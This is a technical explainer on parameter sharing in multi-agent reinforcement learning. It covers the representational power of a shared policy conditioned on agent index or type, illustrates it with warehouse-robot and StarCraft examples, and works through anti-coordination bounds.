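# Parameter sharing in multi-agent reinforcement learning: what one policy conditioned on agent type can and cannot represent

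## Games with many learners, and why they share a network

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that brought more reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several such programs, called agents, act in one environment, and each agent's reward depends on what the others do. Researchers apply it to traffic signals, teams of robots, self-driving cars and, more recently, groups of language models that divide up a task.

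Parameter sharing is one of the most common design choices in multi-agent reinforcement learning. A neural network is a function whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called its weights or parameters. A designer could train a separate network for each agent, but under parameter sharing all agents use a single network. Usually the network also receives a few numbers that describe the current agent, such as an index number, a set of goals or the shape of a robot's body. Sharing saves memory and training time, but one function then has to produce every agent's behaviour.

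### Two robots and two charging bays

In one small game, two warehouse robots need to recharge, and there are two bays, left and right. At every step, each robot drives to the left bay, drives to the right bay, or waits. A robot that has a bay to itself docks and gets a reward of 1. Two robots that drive to the same bay block each other, back out, and get nothing on that step. An episode, which is one complete run of the game, ends when both have docked.

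This is a Markov game, the standard model for such problems. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) defines it as a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, the probability of each next state given the current state and all agents' actions, a reward function for each agent, and a discount factor. Here the state consists of both robots' positions and battery levels and which bays are free.

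Neither robot has access to all of that. Each has only a private observation, such as its own battery reading and camera image. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, account for this by adding two items to the list, a set of possible observations for each agent and a rule for how likely each observation is. The result is a partially observable Markov game (Terry and many others use "stochastic game" as a synonym for "Markov game").

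A robot's history is everything it has observed and done so far in the episode. Its policy is a rule that turns the history into a probability for each action, written $\pi(a \mid h)$. For example, if the battery is low, both bays are free and the robot has tried nothing yet, the policy might assign probability 0.5 to left and 0.5 to right. In modern systems a neural network computes these probabilities. It is often a recurrent network, which carries a running summary of the history from one step to the next.

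The quantity to maximise is the discounted return. With $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ for the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, it is

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a robot that docks at once has a return of 1, and a robot that docks on the third step has a return of 0.81. Because the game and the policies both involve chance, we use the expected return. Robot 1's expected return depends on robot 2's policy as well as its own. For example, driving left helps robot 1 if robot 2 drives right, but otherwise wastes a step.

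Rewards can go to individuals or to the team. In the bay game as described, each robot is rewarded only for its own docking. A designer could instead give both robots a reward of 1 whenever either of them docks. Fully cooperative problems with one team reward and private observations are called decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes (Dec-POMDPs). Team rewards express the designer's goal, but they make it harder to tell which robot earned the reward, because a robot that sat still is also rewarded when its partner docks. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Egorov and Kochenderfer, 2017) compared both schemes and found that individual rewards consistently made training converge better, even though it scored the finished policies by the team reward.

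### How the weights change

Much of the work on sharing uses policy-gradient learning. The agents play a batch of episodes with their current policies. For every action that an agent took, the algorithm adds up the discounted reward that followed. It then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that makes this action more probable after this history, and the size of the shift is proportional to the reward that followed. Over many batches, actions that tend to precede high reward crowd out the rest. With $\theta$ for the weights and $G$ for the discounted reward after action $a$, each action contributes

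$$G \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h)$$

to the update, where the $\nabla_\theta$ term is the direction in which the log-probability of $a$ rises fastest.

Suppose robot 1 chooses only between the left and right bays, if we ignore waiting, and the last layer of its network holds one score for each bay. The network exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum to get probabilities, so equal scores give each bay a probability of 0.5. The robot goes left, docks, and receives a return of 1. With a step size of 0.1, the update raises the left score by 0.05 and lowers the right score by 0.05, which increases the probability of going left from 0.50 to about 0.525. Most algorithms first subtract from $G$ an estimate of the return the agent could have expected, so that only better-than-expected actions gain probability. A second network, the critic, computes this estimate.

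When several agents learn at once, each agent's environment changes as the others adjust their behaviour. Zhang and colleagues describe this environment as non-stationary and point out that this invalidates most of the theory built for single agents. For example, robot 1 may learn that choosing left is rewarded because robot 2 happened to favour right at the time. Once robot 2's behaviour drifts, what robot 1 learned is out of date.

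Designers can reduce the problem because training usually takes place in a simulator, where the learning algorithm has access to everything. After training, the agents act on their own observations. This approach is called centralised training for decentralised execution. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it broadly, allowing training to use any information the agents will lack later, including the other agents' policies and network weights. A critic may therefore take all the agents' observations and actions as input. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this is possible because the critic is not used after training.

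In *Per-Shipment Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intermodal Freight Routing Under Hurricane Disruption*, Sharmin, Camur and colleagues (2026) trained agents at ten hubs of a simulated transport network to route shipments while a storm closed links. Each agent bases its decisions on 83 numbers, nearly all local to its hub, since a dispatcher in a real hurricane can't count on having information about the whole network. Agents trained with a critic that used only those 83 numbers moved more freight than agents trained with a central critic that used 630 numbers covering all ten hubs. A likely reason is that the local numbers changed after every dispatch, while the central critic's inputs were updated only once per time step.

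### One network each, or one for everybody

Pooled training doesn't determine how many networks to use. With separate policies, each agent has its own network and shares no weights with the others. With a shared policy, all agents use one set of weights. Gupta and colleagues also tried a single controller that receives all the observations and chooses all the actions. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, so ten robots with three actions each have $3^{10}$, or 59,049. Choosing each robot's action separately cuts the network's outputs to 30, but the controller still needs every robot's observations at every step, and it generally did worse than both separate and shared policies on their three test tasks.

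Now suppose there are ten agents, a policy network has 100,000 weights, and a training batch contains 1,000 steps of play from each agent.

| | Separate policies | One shared policy |
|---|---|---|
| Weights to train | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Steps of experience behind each weight's update | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Weights that each agent needs when acting | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The figure of 100,000 is realistic for this kind of work. A network with the freight system's 83 inputs and 17 outputs and two hidden layers of 256 units would have about 92,000 weights. An index for ten agents would add only 2,560 more, because it needs one extra input per agent, each feeding 256 units.

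The middle row matters most. Under separate policies, what robot 3 learns about approaching a bay at an awkward angle stays with robot 3, and the other nine have to find it out for themselves. Under sharing, the algorithm treats the ten agents' experiences as ten separate sequences lived through by the same policy. Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues (2020), in *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games*, write the update as a plain average,

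$$\nabla^{\text{shared}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i ,$$

where $n$ is the number of agents and $g_i$ is the policy gradient computed from agent $i$'s experience. Sharmin and colleagues make the same count for their hubs: the number of training steps that feed the network rises by a factor equal to the number of agents, with no extra simulation. (All their learned versions share the policy, so their results don't isolate how much the sharing itself contributed.)

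The benefit is at most tenfold. Ten robots in one room have overlapping experiences, so their 10,000 steps carry less information than 10,000 independent steps would. Pooling also helps only to the extent that the agents should behave alike in similar situations. If robot 3 is a forklift and robot 4 is a vacuum cleaner, much of what suits one is useless to the other, but the average above still mixes the two.

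Sharing a network does not remove non-stationarity, because the teammates' policy still changes with every update. Gupta and colleagues list non-stationarity as a drawback of separate policies, but in the same paper they suspect it caused the poor results of Q-learning with replayed experience when all the agents shared a network.

### Where the practice came from

Parameter sharing is older than deep learning. Tan's 1993 paper *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* simulated hunters chasing randomly moving prey around a grid. Each hunter learned a table of values, one for each combination of observation and action. When two hunters shared a table, it received two updates per step instead of one, and the pair converged much faster than two independent learners, though to the same final performance. Tan added that hunters can share a policy only if they are homogeneous, that is, alike in what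 they can sense and do.

Two years later, Crites and Barto used neural networks instead of a table in *Improving Elevator Performance Using Reinforcement Learning*. They trained controllers for four lifts in a simulated ten-storey building, once with one network shared by all four cars and once with a network per car. They described the shared design as forcing the cars to learn identical policies and the separate one as letting them specialise. The cars sharing a network still moved differently from one another, because each car's own position was among its inputs. The two designs performed almost equally on average squared waiting time, the measure they were trained to minimise. With purely downward traffic, the shared network scored 320 and the separate networks 313. In the test with the most upward traffic, the shared network scored 585 and the separate networks 593. Each system trained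 for 60,000 simulated hours, which may well have been long enough to erase any early advantage from pooling experience.

Deep reinforcement learning adopted parameter sharing in 2016 and 2017 and added the agent's index as an input, which the rest of the subject depends on. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained one recurrent network for a whole team and gave it each agent's observation and index. Agents could differ because different observations led to different internal summaries of the past, and because the index let the network treat two agents differently even when their observations were the same. After training, each agent ran its own copy of the network.

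Gupta and colleagues did the same with policy gradients, again with the index as an input, and described the scheme this way: "the control is decentralized but the learning is not". They also scaled it to a size where separate networks become unwieldy, with 200 pursuers on a 128-by-128 grid and at least 16 of them needed for each capture. But on a task where two-legged walkers carry a package together, performance fell as the number of walkers grew, and policies trained with a few walkers often failed with more.

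Sharing a network saves especially large amounts of memory when the agents are language models, which can have billions of weights each. *Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (2026) describes a search system with five roles, including planning, searching and summarising. One language model plays all five, with different written instructions for each, which avoids storing five separate copies. *UnityMAS-O* (2026), a training framework for such teams, lets the user put all roles on one model, give each its own, or group related roles. According to the paper, separate models encourage specialisation but use more memory and computation.

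How much specialisation a shared network gives up depends heavily on the task. *Prism* (Kim, Oh and Kim, 2026) compared one shared network without an agent index to separate networks on several standard benchmarks. The shared network did better in a foraging game and in StarCraft battles, where good teammates mostly do similar things, because it learned from more data. Separate networks did better on simulated robots whose bodies were divided among several agents, with one agent driving the front legs, for example, and another the hind legs.

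A shared network may be able to represent a set of behaviours but fail to learn it. Every agent of the robot body receives the same observation, so a shared network without an index has to give the front legs and the hind legs the same action probabilities, just as two charging robots with identical histories would have to favour the same bay, which is worse for both. Training cannot fix this. With an index, the network can tell the legs apart and could in principle do whatever separate networks do. But Kim and colleagues report from earlier work that an index is often not enough when agents need to behave very differently, and that it can even hinder learning.

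## Giving the policy the agent's type as an input

An index identifies the agent that a shared network is acting for but doesn't describe it. For example, the index 7 doesn't indicate that robot 7 is a forklift with a weak battery. Vadori and colleagues instead gave their network a description of the agent, which they call its type. A type is a list of numbers that stays fixed during an episode and describes how the agent differs from the others, such as in its goals or its aversion to risk.

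### Types and supertypes

Suppose ten warehouse robots differ in how cautious they are, on a scale from 0 to 1. A designer could fix ten numbers by hand. In the scheme of Vadori and colleagues, the simulator draws them. At the start of each episode it draws agent $i$'s type $\lambda_i$ from a probability distribution that belongs to that agent. This distribution is the agent's supertype, and $\Lambda_i$ stands for the parameters that specify it:

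$$\lambda_i \sim p_{\Lambda_i}$$

Eight of the robots might be couriers, with caution drawn from the range 0 to 0.3, and the other two might carry glass, with caution drawn from the range 0.7 to 1. Courier 3 could get 0.12 in one episode and 0.25 in the next. The designer now chooses two ranges instead of ten numbers, and can assign an eleventh robot to an existing supertype. Over many episodes, the network also trains on far more than ten levels of caution.

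The policy takes the type as an extra input, next to the agent's own observation $s$:

$$\pi(a \mid s, \lambda) = \mathbb{P}\left[a_t^{(i)} = a \;\middle|\; s_t^{(i)} = s,\ \lambda_i = \lambda\right]$$

The left-hand side has no $i$, so two agents can have different action probabilities only if their observations or types differ.

Giving the policy the agent's type $\lambda$ as an input is still ordinary parameter sharing. The agent's observation becomes the pair $(s, \lambda)$, with $\lambda$ fixed within an episode, and the rest of the game stays the same. Any algorithm that can train a shared policy can therefore train this one, with a few more input units.

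The formula omits memory for brevity. A robot just blocked by another at the left bay may have the same camera image as one that has just arrived, but it should probably act differently. The full policy is therefore $\pi(a \mid s_t, h_{t-1}, \lambda)$, where $h_{t-1}$ is the recurrent network's summary of the history.

Vadori, Ardon and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning driven Over-The-Counter Market Simulations*, used types to model currency trading. Dealers quote prices, and clients decide whether to trade at them. A dealer's reward at each step is, in slightly simplified notation,

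$$r = \omega\,\eta\,\Delta P + (1-\omega)\,\Delta m .$$

Here $\Delta m$ is the change in the dealer's average market share. $\Delta P$ is the profit made in that step, minus a penalty that grows with the gains and losses on the currency the dealer holds. The constant $\eta$ puts profit and market share on a comparable scale. A dealer pursues only profit when $\omega = 1$ and only market share when $\omega = 0$. The type contains $\omega$, the size of the risk penalty and the dealer's connections to clients, so a single network has to price cautiously for one dealer and aggressively for another. The paper argues for this design on the grounds that two dealers with slightly different risk aversion should behave similarly, and that training them separately wastes data on learning nearly the same policy twice.

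Dealers and clients have different observations and actions, so the simulation has two shared policies, one for each class of agent.

Each agent knows its own type but not the other agents' types or the supertypes. This differs from a Bayesian game, the standard model of private information in game theory, where the distribution of types is common knowledge. A dealer can still get indirect evidence about its competitors from its own history, which includes the amount of trade it attracts. If its competitors are very risk-averse, for example, the same quoted price will attract a different amount of trade.

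### Type symmetry

Vadori and colleagues make one assumption about the rules of the game, in both papers. Write $z_i = (s_i, a_i, \lambda_i)$ for agent $i$'s observation, action and type, and $z_{-i}$ for the list of the same triples for all other agents. A single function $R(z_i, z_{-i})$ gives every agent's reward. The assumption, type symmetry, has two parts:

- $R(z_i, z_{-i})$ stays the same if we reorder the agents in the list $z_{-i}$.
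- If we relabel all the agents, both before and after a step, the probability of that step stays the same.

With three robots at the charging bays, type symmetry holds if robot 1 loses its dock whenever any other robot drives to the same bay. It fails if robot 2 has right of way over robot 1 for a reason not included in any robot's type.

Symmetry in this sense allows the agents to differ. Because $z$ includes their types, the rules can treat a forklift and a vacuum cleaner very differently, as long as the difference depends only on type. Including a priority number in the type removes the right-of-way problem.

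The assumption exists to make the following quantity well defined:

$$V_{\Lambda_i}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R\left(z_t^{(i)}, z_t^{(-i)}\right)\right]$$

This is agent $i$'s expected return when every agent uses the shared policy $\pi$, averaged over the random draws of types, starting observations and actions. Under type symmetry, if we hold the other agents' supertypes fixed, it depends on the agent only through its supertype. For example, two couriers have the same expected return, although in a single episode one may draw a level of caution that leads to a higher return.

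### The index as a special case

The index that Gupta and colleagues fed to their network fits this definition. Agent 7's supertype is a distribution that puts all its probability on the value 7, so agent 7 has type 7 in every episode and no other agent ever has that type.

If each agent's type is its index, type symmetry does not restrict the game, however much the agents differ. A single reward function can sort the agents in its input by index, restoring their original order, and return the reward that the original rules give to the agent with index $\lambda_i$. Reordering the input makes no difference because the function sorts it first, and the same construction works for the transition probabilities. An index can therefore represent any difference between agents, but it does not describe that difference, so the network has to learn from rewards alone what being agent 7 involves.

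The policy usually receives the agent's index as a one-hot code, a row of zeros with a single 1 at that index, as in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). When the shared network is a language model, the type can be given as text, like the role instructions in *Beyond Monolithic Architectures*.

### One policy in place of many

Terry and colleagues proved that a shared policy that takes the agent's index as an input can represent any set of separate policies. Their construction essentially combines the separate policy tables into one table and uses the index to select each agent's part.

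Agent $i$ has a set of possible observations $\Omega_i$, a set of actions $A_i$ and its own policy $\pi_i(\omega, a)$, the probability of action $a$ after observation $\omega$. Suppose first that no observation can occur for two different agents. Then every observation $\omega$ gives away which agent made it. Call that agent $i(\omega)$ and define a single policy for everybody:

$$\pi(\omega, a) = \begin{cases} \pi_{i(\omega)}(\omega, a) & \text{if } a \in A_{i(\omega)} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

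For any agent, this policy gives exactly the probabilities that its own policy gave.

In most games, different agents can receive the same observation. Both charging robots, for example, may well get the reading "battery low, both bays free". Terry and colleagues therefore attach the index to each observation, so that agent $i$ observes the pair $(\omega, i)$ whenever it would have observed $\omega$. The new game is equivalent to the old one, since each pair is as likely as the original observation was and any agent can ignore the index. Two agents can no longer have the same observation, because their indices differ. The construction therefore applies, and the shared policy is $\pi((\omega, i), a) = \pi_i(\omega, a)$.

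The paper's lemma requires the observation sets to be disjoint, but it wrongly explains this as $\Omega_i \neq \Omega_j$, which means only that the sets are unequal. The proof needs sets with no common element. Suppose robot 1's battery can read low or half, and robot 2's can read half or full. These sets are unequal, but both robots can read "half". If robot 1 should then go left and robot 2 right, no single policy on untagged readings can do both, and $i(\omega)$ has no definite value for that reading. Tagging the observations makes the sets disjoint, so the main result still holds.

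The policies in the proof depend only on the current observation, but the argument also works for histories if the index is attached to the history $h$ instead of the observation $\omega$. Conversely, fixing the index of a shared policy at 7 gives a policy for agent 7. So if a policy can be any function, shared policies with an index and collections of separate policies can produce exactly the same behaviour.

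Without an agent index, a shared policy cannot reproduce every collection of separate policies. *MD-BED* (2026), a paper on teams that choose scientific experiments together, gives a short proof that the best result with separate policies is at least as good as the best result with one untagged policy, because separate policies can all be the same. When several agents have the same type, a shared policy that takes type as an input can reproduce any collection of separate policies in which agents of the same type have the same policy. The next section covers what this excludes.

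Terry and colleagues prove that, with indexing, a suitable policy exists. They describe this as showing that indexing "allows for convergence to optimal policies", but convergence means that the weights approach a good solution during training, and the proof contains no training algorithm. A convergence guarantee can't be carried over from separate policies either, because they have no general one when their environment is non-stationary. An "optimal individual policy" is also optimal only given what the other agents do.

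### Agents with different observations and actions

The formulas above allow each agent its own observation and action sets, but real networks have a fixed number of inputs and outputs. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this as a serious limit of parameter sharing, because agents that share parameters need the same observation and action spaces.

Terry and colleagues use padding to let agents with different numbers of sensor values share a network. If a forklift has 40 sensor values and a vacuum cleaner has 25, the vacuum cleaner's input gets 15 zeros at the end. For actions, they offer two options. The first gives the network an output for every action that any agent has, and each agent uses only the outputs for its own actions. Ten agents with eight actions each would need 80 outputs if no two agents shared an action. The second has only as many outputs as the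 largest action set. If that set has eight actions and the vacuum cleaner has five, the vacuum cleaner uses the first five outputs and ignores the rest. If its five probabilities add up to only 0.8, the program divides each by 0.8 so that they add up to 1.

When agent types share the same outputs, one output can mean different things for different agents. The standard example comes from *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark in which units controlled by learned policies fight a scripted army in the video game StarCraft II. Most units have the actions "attack enemy 1", "attack enemy 2" and so on, but a Medivac, which is a healing unit, has "heal ally 1", "heal ally 2" and so on instead. If both lists start at output 7, a high score there makes a Marine shoot the first enemy and a Medivac heal the first ally.

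A network that receives the unit's type as an input can in principle give output 7 a high score for Marines and a low one for Medivacs. But it has to use some of its weights to do so, and every update that raises output 7 for Marines tends to raise it for Medivacs too. The problem is worse without the type, because a Marine and a Medivac with identical observations get the same scores, even when an output means something different for each.

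*Improving Global Parameter-sharing in Physically Heterogeneous Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) returns to the larger layout. Its unified action space has separate outputs for actions that affect only the unit itself, actions on allies and actions on enemies. With six Marines and two Medivacs against 15 enemies, there are 6 + 8 + 15 = 29 outputs, compared with 21 if healing and attacking overlap. A mask for each kind of unit sets the probabilities of unavailable actions to zero and rescales the others to add up to 1. The Medivacs' probabilities for healing are then unrelated to the Marines' probabilities for attacking, even if the network gives both kinds of unit identical scores.

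Yu and colleagues improved two standard training algorithms on a StarCraft map where eight Marines and four Medivacs fight 23 Marines. The win rate rose from 13% to 81% for QMIX, which learns the value of actions, and from 31% to 74% for MAPPO, a policy-gradient method with a central critic. HAPPO, which gives each agent its own network, won 9% of games. On an easier and more commonly used map, QMIX rose from 85% to 99% but MAPPO fell from 93% to 85%. These figures reflect two changes at once, because Yu and colleagues also trained the network to predict the actions of the other kind of unit.

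Their theoretical argument for the method is weaker than the results. It uses a game with two groups of $N$ agents, in which the team gets a reward of 1 only if every agent picks the action that bears its own number within its group. If all $2N$ agents have the same probabilities $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_N$, the team succeeds with probability

$$\rho_1^2\,\rho_2^2 \cdots \rho_N^2 \;\le\; \left(\frac{1}{N}\right)^{2N}.$$

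For $N = 2$ the bound is 1/16, and for $N = 4$ it is 1/65,536, whereas separate policies always succeed. Yu and colleagues are right up to this point, but they then wrongly conclude that masks restore a success probability of 1. Masks only separate one group from the other. The $N$ agents inside a group still have identical probabilities, so each group succeeds with probability at most $(1/N)^N$, and the bound for both groups together is still $(1/N)^{2N}$. Giving each agent its index as an input would fix this game.

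*Solving Action Semantic Conflict in Physically Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a follow-up from the same university, names the overlap of meanings "action semantic conflict" and tests the method on simulated robots and other environments as well as StarCraft. It repeats the argument about the two groups and also covers a case that the earlier work left open, in which the same command can affect an ally at one point during an episode and an enemy at another. The designer then has to split the command into one for each kind of target.

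### How large the network has to be

Terry and colleagues' construction treats a policy as a table in which the entry for each combination of observation, agent index and action can be set independently. A neural network has a limited number of weights, so adding the agent index to its inputs may not be enough for it to represent every such table.

Suppose two robots face each other, one facing east and the other west, and a free bay is either to the north or to the south. Let $x = +1$ if the bay is to the north and $x = -1$ if it is to the south, and let the tag be $s = +1$ for the robot facing east and $s = -1$ for the one facing west. North is to the left of the robot facing east and to the right of the other. To face the bay, each robot should therefore turn left when $x \cdot s = +1$ and right when $x \cdot s = -1$.

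The simplest network computes one weighted sum and turns left if the result is positive:

$$f(x, s) = w x + u s + b$$

The result is $wx + (b + u)$ for the robot facing east and $wx + (b - u)$ for the other. The tag shifts the result up or down, but both robots have the same weight $w$ on the observation. This holds for any linear layer. As *Feature-wise transformations* (2018) explains, appending a tag to the input is equivalent to adding a bias that depends on the tag.

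A shift isn't enough here. The robots turn the right way in all four situations only if

$$f(1,1) > 0, \quad f(-1,-1) > 0, \quad f(1,-1) < 0, \quad f(-1,1) < 0 .$$

The first two values add up to $2b$, so $b$ has to be positive, but the last two also add up to $2b$, so $b$ has to be negative. No choice of weights works, and a network of this form can get at most three of the four situations right. Two separate networks of the same form can get all four right, with $f = x$ for one robot and $f = -x$ for the other.

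One hidden layer solves the problem. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so two of them together can compute an absolute value: $|z| = \text{ReLU}(z) + \text{ReLU}(-z)$. Four units are enough for

$$f(x, s) = \frac{|x+s| - |x-s|}{2} .$$

| $x$ | $s$ | $\lvert x+s \rvert$ | $\lvert x-s \rvert$ | $f(x,s)$ | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 | +1 | left |
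| −1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | +1 | left |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | −1 | right |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 2 | −1 | right |

The formula also gives the correct sign when $x$ is some other number, such as a noisy sensor reading of 0.3. If $x$ is always exactly +1 or −1, two units and a bias are enough, since $|x+s| - 1$ gives the same four values.

Another solution is to multiply the observation by the tag instead of adding them. *Feature-wise transformations* describes layers that compute $\gamma(s)\,x + \beta(s)$, where the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ both depend on the tag. With $\gamma(s) = s$ and $\beta(s) = 0$, a single unit solves the robots' problem. *HyperMARL* (2024) goes further and uses a second network to generate all of an agent's weights from its index, mainly to make training easier.

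Placing the separate networks side by side gives an upper limit on how large a shared network has to be. Suppose ten agents each have a network with one hidden layer of 256 ReLU units. The shared network then has ten blocks of 256 hidden units, each holding a copy of one agent's weights, plus one extra unit per block to reproduce the bias of that agent's output layer. The tag's weights are set so that each agent's tag adds a large negative number to every unit outside that agent's block. Those units output 0, so the network behaves exactly as the agent's own network did, as long as the observations stay within some fixed range. The shared network has about as many weights as the ten separate ones combined, so it no longer saves memory.

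Most tasks need far less than that, because the agents' policies have much in common. But a shared network the size of one separate network can't reproduce every possible set of ten separate networks. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026) makes the same point using learning theory, showing that sharing weights can only shrink the set of policies a team can express. It treats this as an advantage because a smaller set takes less data to search. Whether the smaller set still contains a good policy depends on the task.

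### Random choices that depend on each other

Terry and colleagues matched each agent's policy one agent at a time. Some team behaviour doesn't break down into individual policies, whether or not the agents have a network in common. Suppose the designer wants the two charging robots to take different bays, with each of the two arrangements coming up half the time. Let $p$ be the probability that robot 1 goes left and $q$ the probability that robot 2 goes left. The robots draw their actions separately, so both go left with probability $pq$. That has to be 0, which means that one of the robots never goes left. Then one of the two arrangements never happens. In general, agents that act separately can only produce joint probabilities of the form

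$$P(a_1, \dots, a_n) = \pi_1(a_1 \mid h_1) \cdots \pi_n(a_n \mid h_n) .$$

Sharing weights doesn't help, since each robot runs its own copy of the network and makes its own random draw. A random signal that all the agents can observe does help. *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026) proves this for two agents that must choose opposite actions. If a public coin comes up heads, robot 1 goes left and robot 2 goes right, and if it comes up tails, they do the reverse. Two arrangements need one bit, and a mixture of $K$ arrangements needs $\log_2 K$ bits, rounded up.

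Letting the agents choose actions in turn also works if each one observes the earlier choices. *Bridging MARL to SARL* (2026) points out that choosing in this way can produce any joint distribution, because any joint probability factors into $P(a_1)\,P(a_2 \mid a_1)$ and so on. However, the agents must then communicate at every step of execution, which decentralised execution is meant to avoid.

A team that only wants the highest return often loses nothing by having its agents choose independently. *More Centralized Training, Still Decentralized Execution* (2022) argues that a joint policy with dependent choices has a counterpart with independent choices and the same expected return. In the bay game, sending robot 1 left and robot 2 right every time earns just as much as randomly swapping their sides. Independent policies can also solve tasks where exactly $K$ agents must act, provided the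 agents can tell themselves apart, because $K$ of them can always act and the others never. *Action-Graph Policies* (2026) presents such tasks as impossible for independent policies, but its calculation has every agent act with the same probability $p$.

The exceptions involve agents that lack information or memory. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) gives an example in which two agents without memory choose between actions A and B and can't distinguish the two hidden states. If each agent tosses its own coin to choose, the team loses $R/2$ per step on average, where $R$ is the size of the rewards and penalties, and no independent policy does better from every starting state. The team does better if one shared coin toss picks the same action for both agents, and the gap grows without limit as $R$ increases.

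## Agents with equal types and histories must act alike

A shared policy is a function of an agent's history $h$ and type $\lambda$, so two agents with equal histories and equal types must have the same action probabilities:

$$h_i = h_j \ \text{ and } \ \lambda_i = \lambda_j \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi(a \mid h_i, \lambda_i) = \pi(a \mid h_j, \lambda_j) \ \text{ for every action } a .$$

Vadori and colleagues call this the "rationality assumption" behind parameter sharing. The name is a little misleading, because two rational players with the same information can still choose different actions. "Equal-treatment assumption" is more descriptive.

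Under this assumption, agents with equal types and histories have the same action probabilities, but they can still take different actions. If two identical robots each go left with probability 0.5, they draw independently and end up at different bays half the time. Once one has gone left and the other right, their histories differ, and the policy can give them different probabilities. If every agent's type is its index, no two agents have equal types, so the assumption has no effect.

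### Reasons for and against equal treatment

The main argument for equal treatment comes from game theory. Haller and Crawford (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, studied players with identical preferences who repeatedly play a game with several equally good solutions and are unsure which one their partner will aim for. Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, explain that players in this model must use identical strategies if nothing distinguishes their positions. For example, a plan might send robot 1 left and robot 2 right. The opposite plan is just as good, and neither robot can find out whether it is robot 1. The numbers exist only in the description of the game, so they give the robots no reason to act differently.

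Whether agents act alike depends on how their actions are defined. Suppose the two bays are to the north and south, and the robots stand between them, one facing east and the other west. If both go left, one goes north and the other south, so they succeed by taking the same action. If both face east, going left takes them to the same bay. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2017) make the general point that one can't determine which strategies are interchangeable without also considering which players are.

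Equal treatment is reasonable in the currency market that Vadori and colleagues simulate, where dealers compete with one another and nobody assigns them roles. The designer of a robot team, however, can number the robots before they start work. Goyal and Janssen point out that in Haller and Crawford's model, players who share a language that distinguishes their positions and actions coordinate from the first round. The restriction therefore comes from a lack of shared labels, which the designer can supply. The labels don't have to describe anything, as long as they differ and the policy links each one to a role.

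### One attempt at two bays

In an anti-coordination game, agents succeed only by choosing different actions. The simplest example is the bay game with a single attempt and no waiting. Each robot chooses left or right, and the team gets a reward of 1 if they choose different bays and 0 otherwise. Separate policies can send robot 1 left and robot 2 right, which always earns 1.

Now suppose that both robots have the same type and history and use a shared policy that goes left with probability $p$. They succeed if one goes left and the other goes right, which can happen in two ways:

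$$J(p) = p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p) \le \tfrac{1}{2} .$$

The maximum is at $p = 0.5$. The two deterministic shared policies, always going left and always going right, both earn 0, the worst possible result. In a problem with a single agent that observes the full state, by contrast, some deterministic policy is always among the best. After training, many practitioners have each agent take its most probable action, which in this game would lower the success rate from one half to zero.

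More training cannot raise the shared network's expected reward above one half, but giving each robot its own network can. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two robots' probabilities of going left. The expected reward is $p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1)$, and its slope with respect to $p_1$ is $1 - 2p_2$. Suppose two separate networks start at $p_1 = 0.51$ and $p_2 = 0.49$ after random initialization. The slope is then $+0.02$ for robot 1 and $-0.02$ for robot 2, so learning pushes the probabilities further apart until robot 1 always goes left and robot 2 always goes right. If a shared network starts at 0.51 for both robots, both slopes are $-0.02$, and learning moves the network back to 0.5.

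### Larger teams

Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended this to a team of $n$ agents, where $n$ is even. Each agent chooses 0 or 1 once. The team gets a reward of 1 if the first half of the agents all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or the other way round. Every other combination earns nothing. Separate policies can earn 1. If the shared policy chooses 0 with probability $\theta$, each of the two rewarded combinations has probability $\theta^{n/2}(1-\theta)^{n/2}$, which is largest at $\theta = 0.5$. The best expected reward for a shared policy is therefore

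$$J_{\text{share}} = 2 \cdot \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{n/2} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{n/2} = \frac{2}{2^n} .$$

With two agents this is the bay game, and its value of 1/2 falls to 1/512 with ten agents. Kuba and colleagues conclude that parameter sharing can be exponentially worse than separate policies as the team grows.

Later papers differ on the reward. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* repeats the game correctly, with two rewarded combinations. *Communication-Efficient Actor-Critic Methods for Homogeneous Markov Games* (Chen, Li and Zhang, 2022) rewards only one, in which the first half of the agents choose 0 and the second half choose 1. It still gives $1/2^{n-1}$ as the best value a shared policy can reach, which is correct only for two rewarded combinations. With one, the best value is $1/2^n$, or 1/4 for two agents.

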